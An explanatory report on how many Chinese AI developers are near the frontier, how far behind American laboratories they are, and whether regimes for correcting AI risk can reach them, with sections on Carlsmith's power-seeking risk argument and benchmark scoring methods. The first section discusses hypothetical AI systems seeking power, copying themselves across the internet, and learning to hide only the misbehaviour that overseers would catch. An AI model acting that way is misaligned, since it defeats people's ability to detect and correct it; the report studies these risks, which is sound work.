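# Chinese AI developers near the frontier: how many there are, how far behind they are, and whether efforts to correct AI risk can leave them out

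## Why the number of developers and their distance from the leaders matter

Chinese AI developers near the frontier are companies that train their own general-purpose AI models and trail the leading American ones by months rather than years. The frontier is the highest general capability that any AI model has shown at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or close to that level. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese group is larger and less clearly defined, and includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

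The number of Chinese AI developers near the frontier and their distance from the leaders matter to some arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, as well as to trade and prestige. These arguments depend on whether societies could notice a dangerous development and correct it in time, and a society can correct only the developers it can reach.

### Frontier models and open weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers using huge quantities of text and code until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Further training on worked problems and human ratings makes it useful for answering questions and carrying out tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly three times as many as its predecessor K2.5, according to the Chinese business-press report *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录*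 (李, 2026).

Adjusting so many numbers takes computing power, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Its speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, over twenty times as many. Only large clusters of specialised chips can perform that many operations in a reasonable time. A developer also needs good data, people who can run the project, and money to pay for it all. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts American spending on the frontier in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

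Matching an existing capability costs less than developing it first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of GPT-4's total. R1 scores well above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single scale. Many companies may be able to afford a capability a couple of years after only one could.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI's data, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, or weights. American leaders mostly keep their parameters on their own servers and sell access. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) notes that developers may also fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). 李 reports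 that on the first day Huawei and Alibaba announced that their hardware could run K3, as did several hosting companies outside China. Open weights make mistakes harder to correct, because a company that sells access can withdraw a dangerous model from every user at once, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of other people's machines.

The Chinese companies came this close to the leaders in little more than three years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to pass it on Epoch AI's index appeared fourteen months later, in May 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) calls R1 the first open-weight reasoning model competitive with OpenAI's o1. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of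 front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The premise that societies will correct course

Carlsmith (2021) sets out a six-step case for catastrophic risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and their models of the world include what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith gave each step a rough personal probability, assuming the steps before it hold.

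| Step (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
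| This scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and found that using low or high values for each step gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. These are one person's guesses from before GPT-4, and they deserve little weight as forecasts. They are more useful for showing where correction enters the argument.

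Correction matters at the fourth and fifth steps. In Carlsmith's sense, it happens when people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. For example, a laboratory might catch its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down. A system that had already hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be far harder to correct. Carlsmith's estimates imply a probability of about 21% that the first three steps all hold. If great harm and permanent loss of control were then certain to follow, the total risk would be near 20%. Carlsmith's estimate is only 5% because it gives humanity a good chance of avoiding or containing the damage, partly because the systems' abilities may be limited, but in large part because Carlsmith is confident that people would respond.

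That confidence rests both on switching off single systems and on the wider changes Carlsmith expects a serious incident to cause. These include product recalls, new laws, different safety standards, international agreements and, in extreme cases, global bans on some kinds of system. A correction regime is any set of laws, agreements or company commitments meant to detect dangerous AI development and to change, slow or stop it. Examples would be a law requiring safety tests before release, a treaty limiting the size of training runs, or a company's promise to pause when its models reach a stated level of danger.

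Carlsmith points to several precedents for restraint, including the retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States after high-profile accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons to fewer countries than one might have predicted in 1950, and the general avoidance of human cloning. Climate change is a counterexample. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions continued, partly because so many separate actors had to change what they were doing.

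The nuclear power and climate precedents differ in a way that Carlsmith does not point out. The United States got what it wanted, fewer reactors at home, regardless of what France did. But a country that cuts its own emissions still suffers the warming that other countries cause. Losing control of a highly capable AI system looks more like the climate case, since a system that can copy itself across the internet does not stay in the country that built it. If so, correcting most developers may achieve much less than most of the benefit of correcting all of them.

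Carlsmith is also wary of counting on warning shots, meaning early failures in weaker systems that people can still contain. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it. A developer that penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, so visible failures may stop while the underlying fault remains. Even when the danger is widely known, some developers may continue because they rate the risk lower or want profit, power or a lead over a competitor. This last problem depends on the developers, so their number, their lag behind the leaders and their governments matter.

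### How many, how soon, and under whose authority

The number of Chinese developers and their distance from the leaders can vary separately, though people often treat them as a single "race with China". Fifty developers five years behind would leave a long time for negotiation, but even one developer a month behind could undermine a pause that all the others observe if it were outside every agreement.

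The number of developers matters because some are more careful than others. Carlsmith argues that once some developers can build dangerous systems, more and more will be able to, and that even if many are careful, some plausibly won't be. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of a failure that nobody contains, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an invented figure, that chance is 14% with three developers and 54% with fifteen.

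That calculation relies heavily on treating each developer's risk as independent. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different systems may be correlated, mainly because developers may all have, or all lack, the same workable method for making them safe. If all the developers would succeed or fail together, going from three to fifteen adds little to the risk. It adds the most when safe methods exist but take extra time or reduce performance, and each developer decides whether to use them. Developers that skip these methods gain a competitive advantage, which puts pressure on more careful developers to cut back too.

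A larger number of developers also makes detection harder. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field only in June 2026, and that within the month its LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A regime working from a list of laboratories drawn up that spring could easily have missed Meituan. The spread of ability across many companies, which Gul counts as a national strength because it leaves China with no single point of failure, also leaves regulators with no single place to intervene.

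Not everyone thinks more developers make things worse. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that correction would be much easier than Carlsmith presumed because a dangerous system would appear alongside other powerful actors and other advanced AI. Rival states and companies keep one another in check now, and Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to do the same; American and Chinese military AIs, for instance, would be built to defend against each other. Aschenbrenner also argued that if one system went out of control, governments could physically cut off its computing power.

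Carlsmith replied that rivalry between AI systems does not by itself protect people, just as competition among humans gives chimpanzees no more say in the world. People's safety depends on whether they can use the tools they control to stay competitive with the systems they can't control. Having many developers helps with this if some of them have AI that is both safe and strong enough to contain the rest. If none do, more developers means more sources of danger without any added protection. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports having several capable and careful developers more than it supports being relaxed about how many there are.

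How far behind the other developers are determines how long a correction that binds only the leaders can hold. The capability gap, or lag, is the time between two developers' or countries' best models, usually given in months. On Epoch AI's index, China trailed the United States by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. If the leaders stopped after a frightening incident, seven months would be long enough for some responses. A company can recall a product within days, and a legislature in a hurry can pass an emergency law. A treaty with inspections is much less likely to be ready in that time, and nobody can promise a solution to the technical problem by a given date.

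The lag can also help. If the leader encounters the danger first, other developers are warned before they have built the same thing, and there are some months to persuade a follower's government. A very small gap removes that time. Very fast progress would too, because then, as Carlsmith points out, even a short lead in calendar time can mean a large difference in capability, and there is less time to learn from failures.

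Aschenbrenner imagined a case of this kind, in which a particularly scary incident and a successful shutdown lead to a moratorium while narrower AI systems help to find a solution. Carlsmith answered that a global moratorium is "a big coordination ask", and that there may be only a narrow band of capability in which a system is frightening enough to prompt one but still too weak to succeed. Most of the difficulty comes from needing the moratorium to be global. Three American companies could arrange one among themselves far more easily, but it would last only as long as their lead over other developers allowed.

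The number of companies can overstate how hard they are to restrain, because that also depends on who can give them orders and enforce them. A dozen Chinese developers under one government that had decided to act might be easier to restrain than three developers under three governments that distrusted each other. An agreement with Beijing would need only one government's consent, although enforcement would still have to reach every company. Without that consent, an American law would restrict American developers but have no direct force over how their competitors in Beijing train models. After the release of Kimi K3, Axios described the resulting choice for Washington. Tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China accelerates, and looser ones could raise the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities.

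Governments can also act indirectly. The November chip rule aims to keep Chinese developers from using data centres in third countries to rent computing power that existing controls already restrict, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule may lengthen the developers' lag, but it does not require them to test a model or to stop when one proves dangerous. Imposing those duties would mean dealing with the companies or their government. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, an analysis from the National Bureau of Asian Research, concluded that leaving Chinese companies out of talks on AI safety would almost certainly be counterproductive to a global approach.

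Open weights limit what even a cooperative government can control. Beijing could order Moonshot to stop training its next model, but neither Beijing nor Moonshot could recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people abroad have already downloaded.

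## Which Chinese companies are near the frontier, and how to count them

Estimates of how many Chinese companies build competitive AI models range from a handful to dozens. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* names four: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Gul names fifteen and mentions dozens. The two articles hardly differ on the facts, but they use different standards for calling a model competitive, and neither states its standard.

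A count of near-frontier developers must state how many months a developer may trail the public frontier, meaning the best released models, excluding systems that laboratories have kept internal. It must also define what counts as a company training its own general models, and specify whose test results it accepts.

### Rules for the count

A company counts as a developer here only if it trains its models from scratch. This excludes companies that fine-tune another company's open weights and products that pass requests on to other companies' models. Axios mentions a Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, which Sakana claims can match Anthropic's Mythos by using American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. Suppliers limit what a company like that can do, so restraining them restrains it too. A company that trains from scratch has the staff, data and chips to keep developing models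 on its own.

Companies that distil, meaning they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, are harder to classify, but they belong in the count because they still run their own training and end up with their own weights. They might slow down if they lost access to the stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

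The model also has to be general. ByteDance's Seedance is among the best video generators in the world, but it does not write software or plan research projects, and those are the kinds of abilities that worry people like Carlsmith. ByteDance therefore counts only if its language models qualify.

Companies' own test results are a poor basis for deciding which ones are near the frontier. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, then ran its own unpublished software test, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model significantly below Opus 4.6, which is older than either. Developers can also choose which tests to headline. Alibaba announced in November that its new Qwen4-Max scored near the top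 of coding benchmarks, but its own charts are more mixed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The model came just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, by 75.7 to 74.2, and well behind it on another, by 48.5 to 59.6.

Requiring independent results favours companies that publish their weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without sending anything to Z.ai. Testing a closed model means using the developer's service, which a government laboratory may not want to do when the developer is a Chinese company. As a result, few outsiders have tested some closed models, and it is hard to tell how close those models are to the frontier.

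The remaining rule is whether to measure each developer's lag at release or on a fixed date. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts Z.ai's lag at six months when GLM-5.2 was released. If Z.ai had released nothing since, its lag would have reached twelve months by December 2026. A developer's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. Measuring at release leaves out that growth, so it can count more developers as near the frontier.

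The right cutoff depends on the purpose. Someone asking which companies could soon catch up with the leading American developer if it paused needs a short cutoff. A regulator deciding which companies to watch would want a longer one, because a company ten months behind may be five months behind after its next release.

### The start-ups

The highest-scoring Chinese model at the end of 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The launch page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, advertises progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Moonshot AI released the weights a little later than the model, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

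On 27 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3.1 Pro 46 points on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that by 6 December K3.1 Pro had 47 points and was in twelfth place, while Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65.

Moonshot's revenue is small for a company near the frontier. NDTV, citing Bloomberg, put its annual recurring revenue at about $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April, and reported that the company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong.

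Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, but investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed and at about $65 billion by mid-July. Its model GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). In this now common design, called a mixture of experts, only part of the model runs for each piece of text, so total size overstates the computing power the model needs.

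Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, also with open weights. It scored 32 on the October index, fourteen points below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund that trades using computer models. It has since raised billions, according to Axios. Its V4.1 Flash came out on 17 September 2026 with a completely new architecture, and an improved version followed on 17 October, according to 快科技's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026). The improved version scored 32 on the October index, the same as GLM-5.3 and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

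By late October, DeepSeek's next generation, V5, had appeared only as a placeholder name in the company's code. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) still described its training as a plan. NDTV reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's earlier V4 Pro comparable to the best closed models of four to seven months before.

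MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, concentrates on coding and office work. In February 2026 it claimed that its M2.5 model was writing 80% of its new code, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). M2.5's successor, M3, scored 44 in June on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and seven points below GLM-5.2. Scores from the older version can be compared with each other, but not with those from October, because several of the tests changed.

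StepFun, another Shanghai start-up, has its own model family and appears on Gul's list, but it is much harder to place. The October announcement from Artificial Analysis names three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but not StepFun.

### The large technology companies

Among the large companies, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has the best claim to be near the frontier. It launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed, though it had released those of earlier Qwen flagships. Three weeks later, 祁 still named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top Chinese model, so Qwen4-Max had either scored below 47 or not yet been ranked.

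Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, did well on Arena, a site that ranks models by its users' votes. When the model came out in August, it became the highest-ranked Chinese model there for text and second in the world for images, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Arena's voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability, so these rankings are weaker evidence of ability than scores on hard tasks with checked answers.

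ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the hardest company to classify. Its assistant Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*, and few companies have more use for a strong model. On 23 June 2026 ByteDance released Seed 2.1 and claimed that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three areas, according to DoNews' *视频生成大模型 Seedance 2.5 将于 7 月初发布* (2026). But in August DoNews carried a report that ByteDance had fallen behind its Chinese peers in language models. The report said this was because the founder, Zhang Yiming, had refused to use distillation as a short cut and had accepted slower progress as a result.

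ByteDance may catch up. DoNews also reported that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Later that month, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) described a restructuring of the division that would build the model.

Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging service, develops the Hunyuan models. In February 2026, Recode China AI counted ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, among a new generation of models trained on text and images together. Huawei, best known for telephones and network equipment, has its own model family and makes the Ascend chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants for V5. All three companies are candidates for the list because they have the money and engineers to train large models, but those resources don't show how well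 their models perform on tests.

### Newcomers from other industries

Xiaomi makes more than a hundred products and released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within twelve months, MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of all text passing through OpenRouter, according to Gul. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 using only Chinese chips, and the model also reached the top three on OpenRouter. Meituan released its first LongCat model in 2025, before the date Gul gives for the company's entry.

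These are measures of use, and a cheap or free model can attract heavy use without being close to the best. A more capable model can also be less popular. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but after a month it had only a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had in the same time. Xiaomi and Meituan may be near the frontier, but their popularity on OpenRouter shows only that customers want their models.

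| Developer | Origin and money | Newest model | Best outside evidence | Rough lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Beijing start-up; about $300m annual revenue; planning to list | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026; 2.8tn parameters; open | 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, December | Probably under 6 months |
| Z.ai | Founded by Tsinghua researchers; listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3, by October 2026; open (GLM-5.2 has 744bn parameters) | 32 on the index, October; GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
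| DeepSeek | Began inside a hedge fund; billions raised | V4.1 Flash, September 2026; open | 32 on the index, October | 4 to 7 months (V4 Pro) |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up | M3, by June 2026; open | Level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, June | 6 to 9 months |
| StepFun | Shanghai start-up | Own model family | Not named in the October results | Unplaced |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group | Qwen4-Max, November 2026; 2.4tn parameters; closed | Qwen3.8-Max top Chinese text model on Arena, August | Probably under 9 months |
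| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Seed 2.1, June 2026; closed | Reported to trail its Chinese peers | Perhaps 6 to 12 months |
| Tencent | Messaging and games group | Hunyuan family | Not named in the October results | Unplaced |
| Baidu | Search company | ERNIE 5.0, by February 2026 | Not named in the October results | Unplaced |
| Huawei | Telecoms and chip maker | Own model family | Not named in the October results | Unplaced |
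| Xiaomi | Phone and appliance maker | MiMo family | Nearly a fifth of OpenRouter traffic | Unplaced |
| Meituan | Food-delivery company | LongCat 2.0, June 2026 | Top three on OpenRouter, June | Unplaced |

Government testers estimated the lags for Z.ai and DeepSeek. The other lags are inferences, and some are rough. The estimate for MiniMax is based on its tie with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate for Moonshot is based on Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the index used that summer, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). The estimate for Alibaba assumes that its model, which is ahead of Kimi K3 in Arena's text ranking, cannot be very far behind it in ability.

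### How many remain under each cutoff

With a cutoff of six months behind the frontier, Moonshot is the only Chinese developer that seems fairly sure to qualify. Z.ai and DeepSeek are borderline, since the British estimate ranges from four to seven months and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 is almost exactly six. Alibaba is also borderline, because the evidence for it is thin. With a cutoff of nine months, five developers qualify: these four and MiniMax. ByteDance is doubtful.

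Extending the cutoff to twelve months adds no developer with certainty, but it adds many possible ones. ByteDance would very likely qualify if an outsider tested Seed 2.1, since even a company that exaggerates is unlikely to mistake a model a year behind for an equal. Xiaomi, Meituan, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and StepFun could also qualify. In October, no model with released weights scored above 32 on Artificial Analysis's test, so any of these companies that had such a model tested was at or below the level of Z.ai and DeepSeek.

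The same rules apply to American developers. Gul lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the October index. Google's best model had 50 points then, but by December its newer Gemini 4 Neon had 62, equal to OpenAI's best and three points behind the leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pass every cutoff.

Meta's position is harder to judge. Its Muse Wonder Full scored highest of any model on one of the nine October tests, so Meta is very unlikely to be more than a year behind, but the result is weaker evidence of the model's general ability. In December, almost all of the top ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth. The best models from Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia were therefore mostly at or below Moonshot's level.

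| Cutoff | Chinese developers inside | Chinese borderline cases | US developers inside | US borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1: Moonshot | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Meta |
| 9 months | 5: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax | ByteDance | 3: the same | Meta, xAI |
| 12 months | 5: the same | ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun, Xiaomi, Meituan | 4: the same and Meta | xAI, Amazon, Nvidia |

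The familiar contrast between three leading American companies and many Chinese ones comes partly from using two standards. Gul counts the American frontier strictly, as three companies, but counts the Chinese one loosely, including anyone with a respectable model family. With a cutoff of six months behind the frontier, there are three or four American developers and between one and four Chinese ones. China's larger numbers appear only with a looser cutoff. At twelve months, there may be as many as twelve Chinese developers, compared with seven American ones.

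All these figures use the lag at release, and counting by the lag in December 2026 is stricter. GLM-5.2 matched the American level of December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at least as good as its predecessor, Z.ai was no more than about twelve months behind at the end of 2026, and DeepSeek, which ties with it, was about as far behind. MiniMax's M3 scored below GLM-5.2, so it probably corresponds to an American model from before December 2025, which would put MiniMax outside even the longest cutoff unless it has something better than M3. Moonshot and Alibaba are least affected because both released flagships in the autumn. The December count is therefore about four developers within a year, plus any untested companies that would do well.

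A dozen or so Chinese companies might be within a year of the leaders, but the number with good evidence behind them is closer to five.

### How the domestic lead changes hands

A list of members also goes out of date quickly. The Chinese company with the strongest tested model has changed repeatedly since DeepSeek released R1:

- January 2025: DeepSeek, with R1. Its V3.1 was still the strongest of the older Chinese models in most of the results that CAISI published late that year.
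- November 2025: Moonshot, with Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.
- February 2026: Z.ai, with GLM-5, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus.
- Early June 2026: MiniMax and DeepSeek together, with M3 and V4 Pro at 44 points each and Kimi K2.6 at 43.
- Mid-June 2026: Z.ai again, with GLM-5.2 at 51.
- July 2026: Moonshot again, with Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max overtook it in August on Arena's text ranking.
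- October to December 2026: Moonshot, with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Most of these places come from rankings of open-weight models, so a closed model from ByteDance could have been the best in China for part of this time without appearing in them.

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the lead changed hands five times. Releases cluster because no company wants to launch just after a rival has released a better model. According to Recode China AI, nearly every leading Chinese developer except DeepSeek rushed to release a flagship model before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, partly for fear that DeepSeek's V4 would come out first. Models in this market stay competitive for months at best. A safety agreement signed only with the leading Chinese developer in mid-2025 would have bound DeepSeek, but by the end of the year a company outside the agreement would have had the better model.

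### Dispersion as a strength

CAISI noted this spread in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It took the release as a sign of "growing depth" in the Chinese sector, with more companies building models at the domestic frontier and the worldwide open-weight frontier. Others reached the same view in 2026. After Kimi K3 followed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 within weeks, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the new release showed Zhipu's success "was not a one-off", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that a growing group of Chinese developers was matching DeepSeek's advances.

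This depth is what Gul means by the lack of a single point of failure. If one or two Chinese companies fall behind, others keep the country near the frontier. Gul adds that a Chinese company may never beat OpenAI or Anthropic on every measure, but different companies may overtake them in different areas, as ByteDance has in video. The companies also have such varied origins, including a hedge fund, a university and a food-delivery business, that outsiders struggle to guess where the next strong model will appear.

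DeepSeek missed the February 2026 round of releases and still had not released V5 by November, but the best Chinese model kept improving because Z.ai and Moonshot kept releasing better ones. Acting against one company would probably have done little to slow China's progress.

The developers would not necessarily fail independently. No single company's failure would stop the field, partly because they learn from one another. GLM-5, for example, uses several design choices that DeepSeek published first, including a method for reducing the computation needed to process long texts, so those ideas would survive if DeepSeek stumbled. But many of the companies depend on the same scarce chips, and at least three, if Anthropic is right, have drawn on the same American model for training data. Trouble with either supply would affect several developers at once, and losing these inputs would slow most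 of the field.

If its companies specialise, a country can lead in video with one, coding with a second and mathematics with a third, and still have no single system that does all three well. That may not affect prestige or exports, but it matters a good deal for the risk from highly capable general systems, because that risk comes from one system having many abilities together.

### Will scarce chips and money shrink the field?

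The opposing view is that so many developers cannot last. Each trains its own flagship model, so a dozen companies split a limited supply of chips and repeat much of the same work. As models grow, each company's share of the chips becomes less adequate. Alibaba's leading model grew from 397 billion parameters in February 2026 to 2.4 trillion in August, and Moonshot's nearly tripled in size with K3.

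Training also needs more computing power after the first stage than it used to. 祁, who runs an AI business, points out that models for long software tasks learn by attempting the work repeatedly in real or simulated environments. Efficient design can reduce the computing power needed for the first stage, but this later training still has to be done. By this reasoning, the smaller companies can be expected to eventually merge, sell themselves or stop training models from scratch.

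Some of the strain is already visible. Moonshot has the country's best model, Kimi K3, but NDTV reports that it stopped taking new subscribers less than two days after the launch because demand had brought its computing capacity close to the limit. At least one company has stopped training its own largest models. In 2025, 01.AI, the start-up of the investor Kai-Fu Lee, turned to adapting DeepSeek's models for business customers instead, which would remove it from a count that requires training from scratch.

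Investors were putting money into Chinese AI developers for much of 2026. Z.ai's market value rose roughly ninefold in the six months after its listing, and it announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion in February and preparing its own listing by July. DeepSeek has raised billions. High valuations can fall quickly, and Z.ai's, at $65 billion, was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. But while its valuation stays high, a company can pay for chips and staff by selling shares, so it has little reason to merge.

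People are dispersing too. More than 70 members of ByteDance's Seed team left within about a year, roughly 30 of them for Tencent, according to a report DoNews carried in April 2026. According to the same report, more than 30 AI companies with founders from ByteDance had raised funding. Most of these companies probably do not train large general models, but this would be a strange pattern for an industry about to consolidate.

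The large companies are also hard to force out. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and Meituan can fund their models with income from shopping, games, advertising, phones or deliveries, even if the models earn nothing. If the start-ups ran short of money, these five could continue and might well buy some of them. Such mergers would leave fewer but richer developers, each with more chips for its largest training run.

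The evidence that fewer Chinese companies are near the frontier is better than the evidence that there are fewer companies overall. In October Moonshot was twelve points behind the American leader, and the next Chinese developers named in the results were fourteen points behind Moonshot. In December no Chinese model was in the top ten. Part of the drop comes from the harder tests introduced in late October, since the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they contain more of the long coding and research tasks on which American models lead.

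Chip shortages may therefore shrink the near-frontier group without shutting down any company. The companies that drop out of the group still matter to anyone trying to limit the risk, because a developer that slips from eight months behind to fourteen is still training models and may reach today's frontier in a little over a year.

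## How test scores are turned into months

Testers estimate a lag in months from test scores. They give many models many tasks, calculate a score for each model, and then find the date when the leading country's best model had the same score as the follower's model. Each step involves a choice, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, different choices give lags from two months to more than ten.

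### From right and wrong answers to a single scale

The simplest score is the percentage of tasks a model solves, but percentages from different tests can't be compared directly. A model that solves 30% of the problems on a research mathematics test is probably better than one that solves 90% of those on a school arithmetic test. Models also rarely take all the same tests, because a test stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks.

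Exam designers have the same problem with students who sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory (IRT), estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses the simplest version of it, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions (a benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models). The chance *p* that a model solves a task is

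*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and the function σ turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit more capable succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit less capable succeeds 27% of the time. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 on every task.

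The capabilities and difficulties are all unknown at first, so a computer program adjusts them until the predicted chances fit the record of successes and failures as closely as possible. Tasks that only the strongest models solve get high difficulties, and models that solve those tasks get high capabilities. Two models can share a scale even if they attempted none of the same tasks, as long as other models attempted some of the tasks from each.

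The predictions depend only on the difference between θ and δ, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and testers can number it as they like. CAISI uses points like chess Elo ratings, in which a 400-point difference means a tenfold change in the odds. It describes 200 points as a threefold change, rounded from 3.16.

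This version of IRT is called one-parameter because it describes each task only by its difficulty. It assumes that a stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, though real models are less consistent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula as

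score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

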